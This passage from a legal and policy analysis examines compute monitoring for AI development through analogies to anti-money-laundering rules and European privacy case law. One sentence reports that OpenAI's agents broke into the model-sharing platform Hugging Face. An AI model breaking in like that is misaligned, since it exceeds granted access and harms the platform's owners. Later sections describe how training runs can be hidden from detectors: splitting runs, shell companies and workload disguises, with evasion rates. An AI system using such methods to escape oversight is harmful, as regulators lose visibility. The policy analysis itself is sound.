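Banks largely ignored the US reporting rules until regulators began to enforce them. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Penalties are now far larger. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts the fiscal year's total at over $1.3 billion. In July 2026 the Dutch central bank fined ABN AMRO €8.5 million for monitoring high-risk customers too loosely, according to Xinhua's *Dutch bank ABN AMRO fined over shortcomings in anti-money laundering framework* (2026).

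The secrecy rule fits badly with the Principles, which call for user notification. Customers who don't know their bank has reported them cannot correct a mistake in the report.

### The version for compute

Egan and Heim would apply their scheme only to customers above a compute threshold, whereas the 2024 US draft rule covered every foreign customer. They suggest initially setting the threshold near the amount of compute used to train GPT-4. A provider would count each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the identity check would lose access.

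When checking a customer, a provider might collect the company's registration papers, the names of its directors, and each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. The customer would describe in general terms what the compute is for, and the provider would watch for use that doesn't match, such as signs of training by a customer who had planned only to run a finished model. The provider would hold personal details about individuals, though it would not read the customer's code or data.

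A provider would also have to report any customer who fits a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Egan and Heim suggest factors such as presence on a US sanctions list, board members with significant ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for much more compute than today's best models need.

### What the reports achieve

FinCEN received 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions in fiscal 2025. Its best evidence that they are useful comes from the US tax service's criminal investigators. Of the investigations they opened that year, 11.7% started with a filing, and about nine in ten of these started with a suspicious activity report. Cash reports, although more than four times as numerous, started only about 1% of all the investigations. The main subject appeared in at least one filing in 88.6% of the investigations,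 but this is a weaker measure and shows little on its own, because the investigators search the database in nearly every case and may find only what they already know.

The Dutch figures show the same difference. FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026) counts over 3 million reports of "unusual" transactions in 2025, of which the unit's analysts pass on those they judge suspicious. The review gives the share of each kind of report, from which one can estimate how often each kind proves useful:

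| | Reports triggered by a fixed amount or rule | Reports triggered by suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all reports | 60% (about 1.8 million) | 40% (about 1.2 million) |
| Share of the 92,043 transactions declared suspicious | about 13% (12,000) | about 87% (80,000) |
| Declared suspicious per 1,000 reports | about 7 | about 67 |

The rates are rough, because banks may have reported some of these transactions in earlier years. FIU-the Netherlands also finds the automatic reports useful as background once an investigation has begun. Still, a report based on suspicion was about ten times as likely to produce a result. Just over half of the suspicious transactions involved people investigators already suspected, much as the phone records gave the FBI information about people it already knew.

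Other European figures are similar. *From Suspicion to Action*, a 2017 study by Europol, the EU's police agency, found that authorities investigated only about 10% of suspicion reports further, a share that had not changed since 2006. Lithuania's share is somewhat higher, but by a looser measure. Its unit received about 102,000 reports in 2025 and assigned 21,295 of them to analysts for detailed work, according to FCIS's *Money laundering prevention*. Germany's unit sent 24% fewer analytical reports to other authorities in 2025 than in 2024, although it received more suspicion reports. The unit says it now concentrates on riskier cases, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*.

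The effect on crime is much harder to measure. In a 2020 article in *Policy Design and Practice*, Ronald Pol estimated that the rules stop less than 0.1% of criminal money, and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. Europol's figure for the EU is higher, but authorities there still recover less than 2% of criminal proceeds a year, according to Mondaq's *Europol's first financial and economic crime threat assessment*. Nobody knows the total amount of criminal money, so these percentages are partly guesses. They also leave out deterrence. The rules can make criminal money harder to use even when no authority seizes it, for example when a drug dealer keeps cash in a garage because banks ask questions.

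### Who pays

The Netherlands Court of Audit reports in *Anti-money laundering checks* (2026) that Dutch banks' compliance costs rose from €1.16 billion in 2021 to about €1.6 billion in 2024, when eight banks alone had 13,000 full-time staff working on compliance. Banks reported over 530,000 unusual transactions in 2024, so compliance cost about €3,000 per reported transaction, although the money also pays for checks that lead to no report.

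Anti-money-laundering checks also burden customers. The Court of Audit looked at three groups: former politicians and judges, religious institutions, and restaurants and similar businesses. Some people in the first two groups could not open an account, lost the one they had or could not send money to family abroad. Mosques had to explain transactions that involved neither cash nor foreign transfers, while the Catholic and Protestant churches interviewed did not. Most of the restaurants reported no great trouble, even though their industry has a high risk of money laundering. Of the reports the Court examined, 61.8% concerned people with foreign-sounding surnames. It could not explain this and did not call it proof of discrimination.

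The auditors rejected the usual defence of treating groups differently. They reasoned that it might be justified if the approach worked and followed actual risk, but neither the ministers nor the central bank evaluates the results. The audit's *Executive summary* (2026) adds that the intelligence unit does not check the quality of the reports and does not know which ones it has dealt with. The auditors were applying standards of good administration, but a human rights court would raise much the same point when testing necessity.

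### What the courts have accepted

Article 8 of the European Convention covers bank records, as the 2026 judgment on Italian tax officials confirmed, but a duty to report customers can still comply with it. In *Michaud v. France* (2012), a Paris lawyer challenged the rule that made lawyers report clients they suspected of laundering. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation because the duty did not cover a lawyer's work in defending clients, and because the reports went first to the head of the bar, who checked them before anything reached the state. A compute law could copy this arrangement for customers such as newspapers by sending a provider's report to an independent body first.

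The best-known defeat for the anti-money-laundering regime concerned public access to ownership records. A 2018 EU directive let anyone look up who owned a company. One owner, identified as WM, argued that this exposed him and his family to kidnapping and extortion. In *WM and Sovim v. Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU struck the provision down. It agreed that public access could help prevent money laundering, but objected that an unlimited number of people could see and copy the data. An earlier rule had limited access to those with a legitimate interest. The European Commission said "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the Court held that this difficulty did not justify giving everyone access.

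Anti-corruption campaigners criticised the judgment because journalists use such registers to expose hidden wealth, and several countries immediately closed theirs to the public. But the Court had recognised that the press has a legitimate interest, and a 2024 directive gives journalists and campaign groups access on that basis. The case did not concern access by banks and authorities. By analogy, a state could probably keep a confidential list of the people behind large compute customers, but would need a separate justification for publishing it.

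Legislators have started to question reporting thresholds. The US threshold of $10,000 dates from the 1970s and would be about $77,000 if it had risen with prices. A 2025 Senate bill proposed raising it to $30,000. In the Netherlands, a change in EU law ended the automatic reporting of crypto transactions of €15,000 or more. Reports from the sector fell by 44% in 2025, partly because of this change and partly because a new rule moved many foreign firms' reports to their home countries. The Dutch financial intelligence unit says its intelligence has not suffered, because European units exchange the relevant transactions. According to the Court of Audit, Dutch banks also have to report on weaker grounds than banks elsewhere in the EU. New EU rules will end this difference in 2027.

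### How far the analogy holds

Monitoring AI computing power need not produce as many reports as banks file. The US Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds for AI reports, so an official could read every report and telephone the sender. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far above or far below the threshold, which would leave few borderline cases.

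A fixed reporting threshold should also work better for compute than for money. An authority learns almost nothing from a report of a €15,000 card payment, because such payments are common and legal. But if it wants to know about every training run above 10^26 FLOP, each report is useful even when the laboratory is harmless. The report also wouldn't need to be kept secret from the laboratory, which already knows how much compute it has used and could correct any errors.

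The analogy is weakest on what counts as suspicious. Banks look for signs of known crimes, and FinCEN helps them by publishing advisories and studies, a dozen in fiscal 2025, on patterns such as oil smuggling and payments for fentanyl. Police can later say whether a report led to a conviction. Nobody has a comparable record of dangerous training runs, and hardly any country makes training a dangerous model a crime in itself.

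Without such knowledge, providers would probably report too much. Suppose a report costs a provider $500 to prepare, and failing to report a customer it should have reported costs $250,000, the lower of the two maximum fines in the US draft rule of 2024. If the authority always discovers the omission, reporting pays whenever the chance that the customer is reportable exceeds

500 ÷ 250,000 = 0.2%

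By this calculation, which leaves out the harm to the customer, the provider should report someone who is 99.7% likely to be harmless. In a 2011 article, the economist Előd Takáts called this "crying wolf" and showed that higher fines can make a bank's reports less informative, because the authority can no longer tell which ones the bank takes seriously. Reports from Dutch credit card companies rose from 10,771 in 2023 to over 420,000 in 2024, mainly because the central bank told the companies to report all fraud, including past cases.

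A government can avoid most of this by fining providers only when they fail to file reports triggered by a numerical threshold. Egan and Heim's high-risk profile would partly help, because the government rather than the provider would decide what counts as risky. But providers would still have to judge whether a customer has "significant ties" to a country, and most of the suggested factors describe who the customer is rather than what it is doing. A provider that could not recognise a dangerous project would rely on nationality instead. It might also find it cheaper to turn away a small start-up with Chinese-born directors than to investigate it, much as Dutch banks turned away mosques. The risk is smaller if the scheme covers only customers who spend tens of millions of dollars, because a provider would be very reluctant to lose them.

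Some methods of evading anti-money-laundering reports would also work against reports on computing power. Bank customers split large sums into deposits just below the reporting limit, a practice called structuring. A developer could similarly split a training run among providers, though the run would be slower. In the United States, more than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to exchange information on suspected laundering. Cloud companies that did the same might break competition law, so Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest. Customers could also hide their identity behind shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of beneficial owners would help to expose these companies, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States.

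One part of the anti-money-laundering regime does not require banks to suspect anyone. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, investigators with credible evidence against a person can ask thousands of institutions at once whether that person is a customer. In fiscal 2025, they made 1,065 such requests covering 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. A cloud provider could answer the same question from its customer list without evaluating anyone's AI model. Such requests are much closer to targeted surveillance than routine suspicion reports are, though they cannot identify a developer whom nobody yet suspects.

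## Compute thresholds as a way to target monitoring

Most proposals for compute monitoring try to find developers whom nobody yet suspects by setting a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies to everyone. EU law is the closest guide to whether this counts as targeting, because the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has ruled on when a state may require data to be kept about people who are not under suspicion.

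### The demand for objective criteria

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the CJEU struck down a 2006 directive that made phone and internet companies keep everyone's traffic data for six months to two years. The Court agreed that fighting terrorism and organised crime was of the utmost importance, but held that such an aim, "however fundamental it may be", does not by itself make a measure necessary. The directive affected practically the whole European population, including people without even a remote link to serious crime and those bound by professional secrecy, such as lawyers. It was not limited to a particular period, area or group of likely offenders.

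After this judgment, the Swedish phone company Tele2 stopped keeping the data, and the authorities ordered it to resume. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson and Others* (2016), the CJEU again rejected general retention, but said a state may have data kept as a precaution if "objective evidence" identifies a group whose data are likely to reveal at least an indirect link with serious crime and to help fight it or prevent a serious risk to public security. The Court gave the example of an area where the evidence shows a high risk of such crimes. The criteria for choosing the group must also limit in practice how many people the measure affects. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court added that these criteria must not discriminate.

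The Court set stricter conditions for looking at the data. Police can normally see only the records of people they suspect of involvement in a serious crime. When terrorism threatens vital interests such as national security, they may also see other people's records if there is objective evidence that the records could effectively help fight terrorism in that specific case.

### Whether a compute threshold qualifies

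A compute threshold is objective and doesn't depend on anyone's nationality. Like the Court's geographical example, it identifies a class in which the risk is thought to be higher, and membership doesn't imply wrongdoing. The evidence is that more training compute tends to produce more capable models, and that some capabilities are dangerous. This link between compute and danger is indirect, but the Court accepts an indirect link.

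The analogy is also weaker because the CJEU asked for a link with serious crime, and training a large model is not a crime. A government would have to persuade a court that a link with a serious risk to public security is enough. In the government's favour, the CJEU reviewed the phone data strictly because they allow very precise conclusions about people's private lives, and a laboratory's report on a training run allows hardly any such conclusions.

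The proportionality of a compute threshold depends largely on whether it limits the collection of data or only access to it. If developers report their own runs, officials receive nothing about anyone below the threshold. But a law could instead make every provider log every customer's chip-hours for years so that officials can later identify those who crossed the threshold. Such a law would collect data about everyone and would resemble the EU's 2006 Data Retention Directive. Providers can avoid this by calculating totals from their existing billing records and deleting those records on the usual schedule.

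### What 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP amount to

An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of its peak performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. This is slightly more optimistic than the 30% behind the earlier figure of 93 million chip-hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours

The costs below assume a rent of $2 to $3 per chip-hour.

| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
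|---|---|---|
| H100 chip-hours | 6.9 million | 69 million |
| Time on 10,000 chips | 29 days | 289 days (over nine months) |
| Rental cost | $14–21 million | $139–208 million |
| Known models above the line, mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Their developers | 12 | 2 |
| Rough estimate of developers, end of 2026 | 24 | 11 |

The assumed rent fits the little that developers have disclosed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates from benchmark scores that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At these prices, that would cost $50–75 million, and Anthropic's chief executive has put the cost at a few tens of millions.

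The 2025 counts also come from Epoch AI's list and are uncertain, because estimates based on benchmarks are off by a factor of 2.2 on average and another 22 models might be above the lower threshold. The figures for 2026 are extrapolations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, which implies about 65 now if growth is steady. For 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80. Dividing by the 2025 average of almost three models per developer gives 24 developers above 10^25 FLOP and 11 above 10^26 FLOP.

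Even if these estimates are too low by half, either threshold covers a few dozen organisations, whereas the 2006 directive covered hundreds of millions of people. The lower threshold is about 3,500 times the compute of the lone researcher with eight chips. The newspaper that searched leaked files did not train a model, so a training threshold does not apply to it.

### The thresholds in current law

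The EU has the lowest general threshold. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total (European Commission, *Article 51*, text of July 2026). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents, but may argue that its model is an exception. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to such models, although the unit that evaluates them had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

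California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a transparency report for each model, set up channels for whistleblowers, and report safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone has died or suffered serious injury, according to the National Law Review. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also, among other duties, publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

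New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both state laws bind only developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier failed California bill, would also have put duties on compute providers. Neither law therefore requires cloud companies to report on their customers.

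The federal threshold in Executive Order 14110 ended with the order. Congress has been considering the FRONTIER Act, and in August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee vote in September. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam also wanted to add provisions on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A federal definition could change California's, because the state's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with federal law where this suits the purposes of SB 53.

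A laboratory that trains a model with 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission if it offers the model in the EU, but the model falls below the threshold in both states. The legislatures used the same kind of evidence but set thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. A court would probably tolerate this difference, since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a government should be able to explain why it chose the one it did.

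### Objections and replies

Some dangerous models fall below all of these thresholds. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 points to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which performed about as well as much larger models with far less compute (van der Geest 2025, *Bigger Might Not Be Better*). She expects developers to optimise their models to stay under a threshold. Legislators can partly address this by setting a lower threshold for a specific danger, as the 2023 executive order did for models trained on biological data, or by letting an authority designate individual models, as the EU does. Designation works only if the authority learns of the model by some means other than the threshold, such as published test results.

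Thresholds also cover models that seem harmless. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo, which generate video and are unlikely to help anyone design a pathogen. The usual reply is that notification costs a large company little and that a developer can contest the presumption. France and Germany were more concerned about the burden and pushed the Commission to raise the threshold to help local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. California's revenue limit spares small companies its heaviest duties, but revenue measures whether a company can afford to comply, and a start-up with rich investors and no sales could train an equally dangerous model.

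Splitting a run among providers is less of a problem for these laws than for a rule that relies on each provider's records. The EU and California count all the compute that went into a model, wherever the developer rented it, so a developer who splits a run still has to report it. But a developer who splits a run and doesn't report it can go unnoticed, because regulators depend on developers' own figures. California also counts later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). However, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a developer is covered only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. A student who fine-tunes somebody else's enormous model is therefore exempt. This keeps the law targeted, but it also exempts a student who removes the model's safety training.

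Training thresholds don't cover what people do with existing models, even though extra computing time can make these models more capable. Goemans and colleagues note that it helped DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks. One remedy is to require developers to monitor their own products for misuse, which need not give the state any customer records. A threshold on the chips that a customer rents, like the one in the US remote-access rule of November 2026, does cover use, but it also covers many businesses that only run finished models.

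Van der Geest's broadest objection is that harm often has nothing to do with the scale of computation. The Dutch tax agency used a simple risk-profiling algorithm that wrongly marked people as benefit fraudsters, often because of dual nationality or low income, and some families lost custody of their children. The algorithm was too small for any compute threshold to have caught it. The case strongly supports regulating how public bodies use algorithms, as the AI Act does separately for high-risk uses, but it gives little reason to monitor more compute. An authority that monitored every small computation would still not learn how an official treats a benefit claim. Van der Geest does not propose such monitoring, and would keep FLOP as one input among many.

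Several of these objections are weaker if crossing the threshold leads only to further inquiry. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compute is most useful as an initial filter for models that need closer evaluation. The CJEU sets separate conditions for retaining data and for accessing it, and compute monitoring could be divided in a similar way. A run above 10^26 FLOP would justify requiring a short notice with the developer's name, the amount of compute and the dates. To demand test results or access to the model, the authority would need evidence about that model, such as a poor safety record or high scores on questions about weapons. The developer of a harmless video model would then only have to submit the notice. The present EU rules are less graduated, since a single threshold triggers both the notification and the full set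 of duties.

### The threshold trap

Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. In its 2025 comments on a draft report by California's working group on frontier AI, the Institute for Law & AI attributes this partly to more efficient methods and distillation. It recommends updating thresholds rather than abandoning them. Updating them is difficult because a government can have good grounds either to raise or to lower them.

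Suppose again that the compute needed for a dangerous ability halves every year, starting from 10^26 FLOP in 2026. By 2036, the ability would take about 10^23 FLOP, or 68,000 H100 chip-hours, which would cost $140,000 to $200,000 at the prices assumed above. To keep finding every project that could produce the ability, the authority would have to lower its threshold about a thousandfold. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, compared with two above 10^26. In 2036, a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover university groups, small firms and probably some hobbyists.

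Each reduction in the compute threshold weakens the claim that the monitoring is targeted. If one of 10 covered projects is dangerous, officials have a fair reason to look at all of them. If only one of 10,000 is dangerous, almost all the data they collect concerns people who pose no danger, and more of those people are individuals with a private life to protect. The government can reply that the danger has also grown because many more people can now afford to develop the dangerous capability. That may well be true, but *Digital Rights Ireland* held that a grave danger does not by itself justify collecting everyone's data.

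Epoch AI projects that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030, so a threshold fixed at that level would gradually cover ordinary commercial developers. It would also miss models that reach the same capabilities with less compute.

So far, most of the pressure has been to raise thresholds. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but had not committed to a change by April 2026. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, how to keep the definition "at the frontier". Only the legislature can change the definition, because lawmakers removed a provision that would have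 let the Attorney General do so by regulation (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

A threshold that rises with the largest models keeps monitoring narrow, and European courts would probably accept it most readily. But it lets the authority detect a dangerous ability only while that ability is new, not once it becomes cheap to train. The government would have to prepare defences before then. At the rate assumed above, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will cost about $2 million to train in six or seven years, or sooner if chips also become cheaper.

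## Choosing the least intrusive measure that works

A compute threshold determines which developers a government monitors, but not how closely. Officials could ask these companies for a one-page notice, collect usage records from their cloud providers, or read their training code. Human rights law narrows this choice through the necessity requirement, also called the least-restrictive-means test.

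Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, gives the classic statement of the test in *Necessity* (2012). Of all the means that would advance a law's purpose, the legislature has to choose the one that limits the right least. An alternative therefore defeats a measure only if it meets two conditions:

1. It is less intrusive.
2. It achieves the aim about as well.

Suppose reports from cloud providers would reveal nine of every ten large training runs and expose 1,000 customers to the authority, while reports from developers would reveal eight and expose 20. Provider reporting passes the necessity test if the court requires an alternative to be equally effective, but fails if the court accepts a slightly less effective one. Even if it passes, the court must still decide under the proportionality test whether revealing one more run in every ten justifies exposing 980 more customers.

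### How strictly courts apply the test

In *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), a case about a travel ban on a man on a UN terrorism list, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state must rule out any alternative that would do less damage "whilst fulfilling the same aim". In practice, the Court is less strict than this wording. Lavrysen (2018), in *On sledgehammers and nutcrackers*, finds two versions of the test in its judgments, a substantive one that requires the state to adopt the milder measure and a procedural one that only requires the state to consider it.

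*Gülbahar Özer and Yusuf Özer v. Turkey* (2018) is an example of the procedural version of this test. Security forces had killed the applicants' children, and the authorities buried them at night, without a ceremony, in a town the parents had not chosen. The Court found a violation because nobody had seriously considered the alternatives, such as a short delay or burial in another city the parents had proposed. By analogy, a parliament that wants cloud providers to report on their customers should be able to show that it first examined whether developers could report on themselves.

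The Court usually examines necessity and proportionality together, so it generally treats the existence of a milder option as one factor in the overall balance, according to the blog Strasbourg Observers (2013). It is even more lenient towards general measures, such as a KYC rule for all providers. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), a case about a ban on political advertising on television and radio, the Court held that the central question about such a measure is not whether the legislature should have chosen a less restrictive rule.

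The Court of Justice of the EU is stricter about personal data. In the farm-subsidy case, *Volker und Markus Schecke*, it faulted the EU institutions for not considering whether to publish less, for instance by naming only people who had received large amounts. British judges explicitly allow the less intrusive measure to be somewhat less effective. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), on sanctions against an Iranian bank, Lord Reed asked whether a less intrusive measure could have been used without unacceptably compromising the aim.

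The word "necessity" causes confusion. In interviews for *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023), some British officials and lawyers used it to ask whether there was a pressing need, and others to ask whether a milder measure was available. A minister who proves that AI could help someone build a biological weapon has shown a pressing need, but not that the state must read customers' code.

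In the United States, the strictness of the test depends on what the law compels. Lu explains that a duty to disclose routine facts, such as chip-hours, need only be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome, so a court would probably not look for milder rules. If a law forced providers to write software that opens customers' encrypted data, she expects a court to treat it as compelled speech and require it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. She thinks a general duty to write such software would fail that test.

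### The measures compared

No court has rated these measures, so the ratings below are arguments by analogy. A "light" measure reveals information mainly about companies or equipment, a "moderate" one connects identifiable customers with their activity, and a "serious" one exposes the content of their work.

| Measure | What the state learns | Whom it affects | What it can detect | How to evade it | Intrusion, and why |
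|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of facilities | Location, owner and capacity of large clusters | Cluster owners | Where a large run could take place | Build abroad or spread chips over small sites | Light: it describes buildings and machines |
| KYC rule and usage records | Who rents chips, how many, when and from where | Every customer the rule covers | Customers with enough chips for a large run | Shell companies, false identities, several providers | Moderate: it connects named people with their activity |
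| Training-run report from a provider | Name of the customer, size and dates of a probable run | Customers above the threshold, though the provider has to total everyone's use | Large runs on rented chips, including concealed ones | Split the run or own the chips | Moderate: a third party reports on the customer, perhaps without its knowledge |
| Developer's own report, with audits | The same facts, which auditors check against invoices and logs | Developers above the threshold and some of their staff | Runs by developers who report or whom auditors visit | Stay silent or falsify the logs | Light: the company supplies the facts and can correct them |
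| Workload classification | Whether a cluster is probably training a model | Every customer on the monitored machines | Undeclared training | Disguise the job, usually at a cost | Moderate: it infers what customers are doing, sometimes wrongly |
| Content inspection | Code, data, weights or outputs | The customer and everyone whose data it holds | Dangerous training data or instructions | Encrypt the work or move it | Serious: it can expose patients, sources and trade secrets |
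| Tracking of chips | Who owns which AI chips | Makers, sellers and buyers | Smuggling and large undeclared stocks | Falsify resale papers, or rent | Light: it records a purchase, not a use |

The ratings depend on how a government drafts the rule. A KYC rule that covers only customers who spend tens of millions of dollars rates close to light, but one without a threshold could expose a newspaper's source. Chip tracking would rate as moderate if the chips also logged their own workloads. An auditor who opens a developer's training data is inspecting content, even if the law calls it something else.

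Courts disagree about how much the number of people affected matters. Janjeva and colleagues recount that in *Bridges* (2020), a case on police use of live facial recognition in Wales, the Court of Appeal refused to multiply a negligible intrusion by the number of faces scanned. But the Court of Justice of the EU counted the breadth of the 2006 Data Retention Directive heavily against it. A government that relies on *Bridges* to justify scanning every customer's workload would therefore risk losing at the EU court.

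### Developer reports or provider reports

A developer and its cloud provider could send the authority the same facts about a training run, but the developer reports only on itself. The provider has to add up every customer's computing use, find the few above the threshold, identify them and pass on information about them. Developer reports are therefore less intrusive, and a government needs provider reports only if they would work noticeably better.

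How much provider reports add to developers' own reports depends on the developers' honesty. Provider reports about well-known laboratories that obey the law but take risks would mostly repeat what the government has already heard. An independent record becomes valuable when a company would hide a training run, because that company's own report can't be trusted. The government should therefore have to show that concealment is a real risk for the group it wants to cover. Evidence that foreign companies rent chips through intermediaries to get around export controls would support provider reports about those customers, but it would do little to justify the same reports about a Californian laboratory that already publishes its safety policy and submits to audits.

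Even where concealment is a real risk, a government may be able to use the provider in a less intrusive way. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could withhold access to a very large cluster until the customer proves that it has notified the government. The customer would show the provider a receipt, and the state would receive no information about customers below the threshold. This would catch a developer who does not notify the government, but not one who splits the run across several accounts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the pessimistic assumption that a cloud's many customers may all be working for a single actor. Against such an actor, a government would have a good argument for combining records from several providers.

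Provider reports add the least to developer reports when the developer owns the data centre, as Google often does. A company that omits a run from its developer report will also omit it from its provider report. In that case, an independent check has to come from auditors or from instruments the company does not control.

### Classifying workloads or reading them

Whether a government may inspect content or only monitor physical signals depends on what it wants to know. If it wants to find large undeclared training runs, content inspection would reveal them, but recent experiments suggest that physical signals often can too.

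Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine signals from Nvidia chips once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. None of these signals contains code, data or model weights. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier was 98.2% accurate at telling training from everything else, and it wrongly labelled about 3% of other jobs as training. They also tested 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with ordinary use of a model or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Against the hardest, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The method also assumes that nobody can falsify the readings. That assumption is reasonable if the suspect rents the chips, but it requires tamper-proof hardware if the suspect owns them.

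A power meter outside the building would reveal even less about customers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from the regular pulse it produces in a facility's electricity use. The pulse occurs because the chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. In simulations, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best disguise tested, which drastically varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a whole day.

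In small experiments, a developer using the disguise also needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. If that holds for a run of 10^26 FLOP, hiding it would add roughly $130 million or more to its cost at the rental prices assumed earlier. But Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and they assumed that one job used 90% of the power. In a cloud facility with hundreds of customers, the pulse would be harder to find, and the meter could not show whose it was. Other machines with a similar rhythm could also cause false alarms.

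These methods are serious alternatives to reading content for finding undeclared training, so a government that inspected customers' code without trying them first would probably fail the necessity test. A 2022 OHCHR report similarly lists metadata analysis among the alternatives to restricting encryption. An alarm also need not lead directly to a search. Heim and colleagues propose that customers declare what they are running and that providers follow up where the classifier is uncertain.

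If the government instead wants to know whether a model could help someone design a pathogen, classification cannot replace content inspection, because the power draw of a dangerous model can look exactly like that of a harmless one. The authority could still use less intrusive methods, such as asking for the developer's own test results or questioning the finished model without seeing its weights or training data. It would need to go further only if it had reason to distrust the results, or if the danger came from something that questioning could not reveal, such as a stock of stolen biological data.

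### *Podchasov* and encrypted workloads

Inspectors can read an encrypted workload only if somebody can decrypt it. The European Court of Human Rights considered a duty to make decryption possible in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russian law required messaging services to store the content of all messages for six months and to give the authorities whatever they needed to decrypt them. The security service demanded the means to decrypt the messages of Telegram users it suspected of terrorism, and another user complained to the Court.

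In Telegram's "secret chats", only the sender's and receiver's devices hold the keys. The applicant argued that Telegram could not open one suspect's chats without weakening encryption for everyone, and the Russian government offered nothing to refute this. The Court recognised that criminals also use encryption, but reasoned that a back door would allow routine surveillance of everybody and that criminals could exploit it. It therefore held the duty disproportionate, after noting calls for other methods of investigation. Groups that intervened in the case had named several, such as examining seized devices. Voorhoof (2024), in *European Court of Human Rights*, considers the judgment highly relevant for all states in the Convention system.

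Many cloud customers keep their own encryption keys. The largest providers also sell confidential computing, in which an isolated part of the hardware processes data that the provider cannot read. A law that required providers to be able to open every workload would in effect ban both, for hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories. Such a law would be disproportionate by analogy with *Podchasov*. It could also defeat its own purpose, since a way into every provider's machines would help thieves steal model weights.

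The analogy to the Telegram case is weaker if the duty is narrow. The Court relied on the fact that Telegram apparently could not limit the damage to particular people, whereas a cloud company can put a customer on separate machines. A law could require only developers above 10^26 FLOP to keep keys available for inspectors, without changing anyone else's encryption. That would still be a serious intrusion for those developers. It would be simpler to serve an order on the customer, who has the keys, and involve the provider only if the customer has vanished or is likely to destroy the data.

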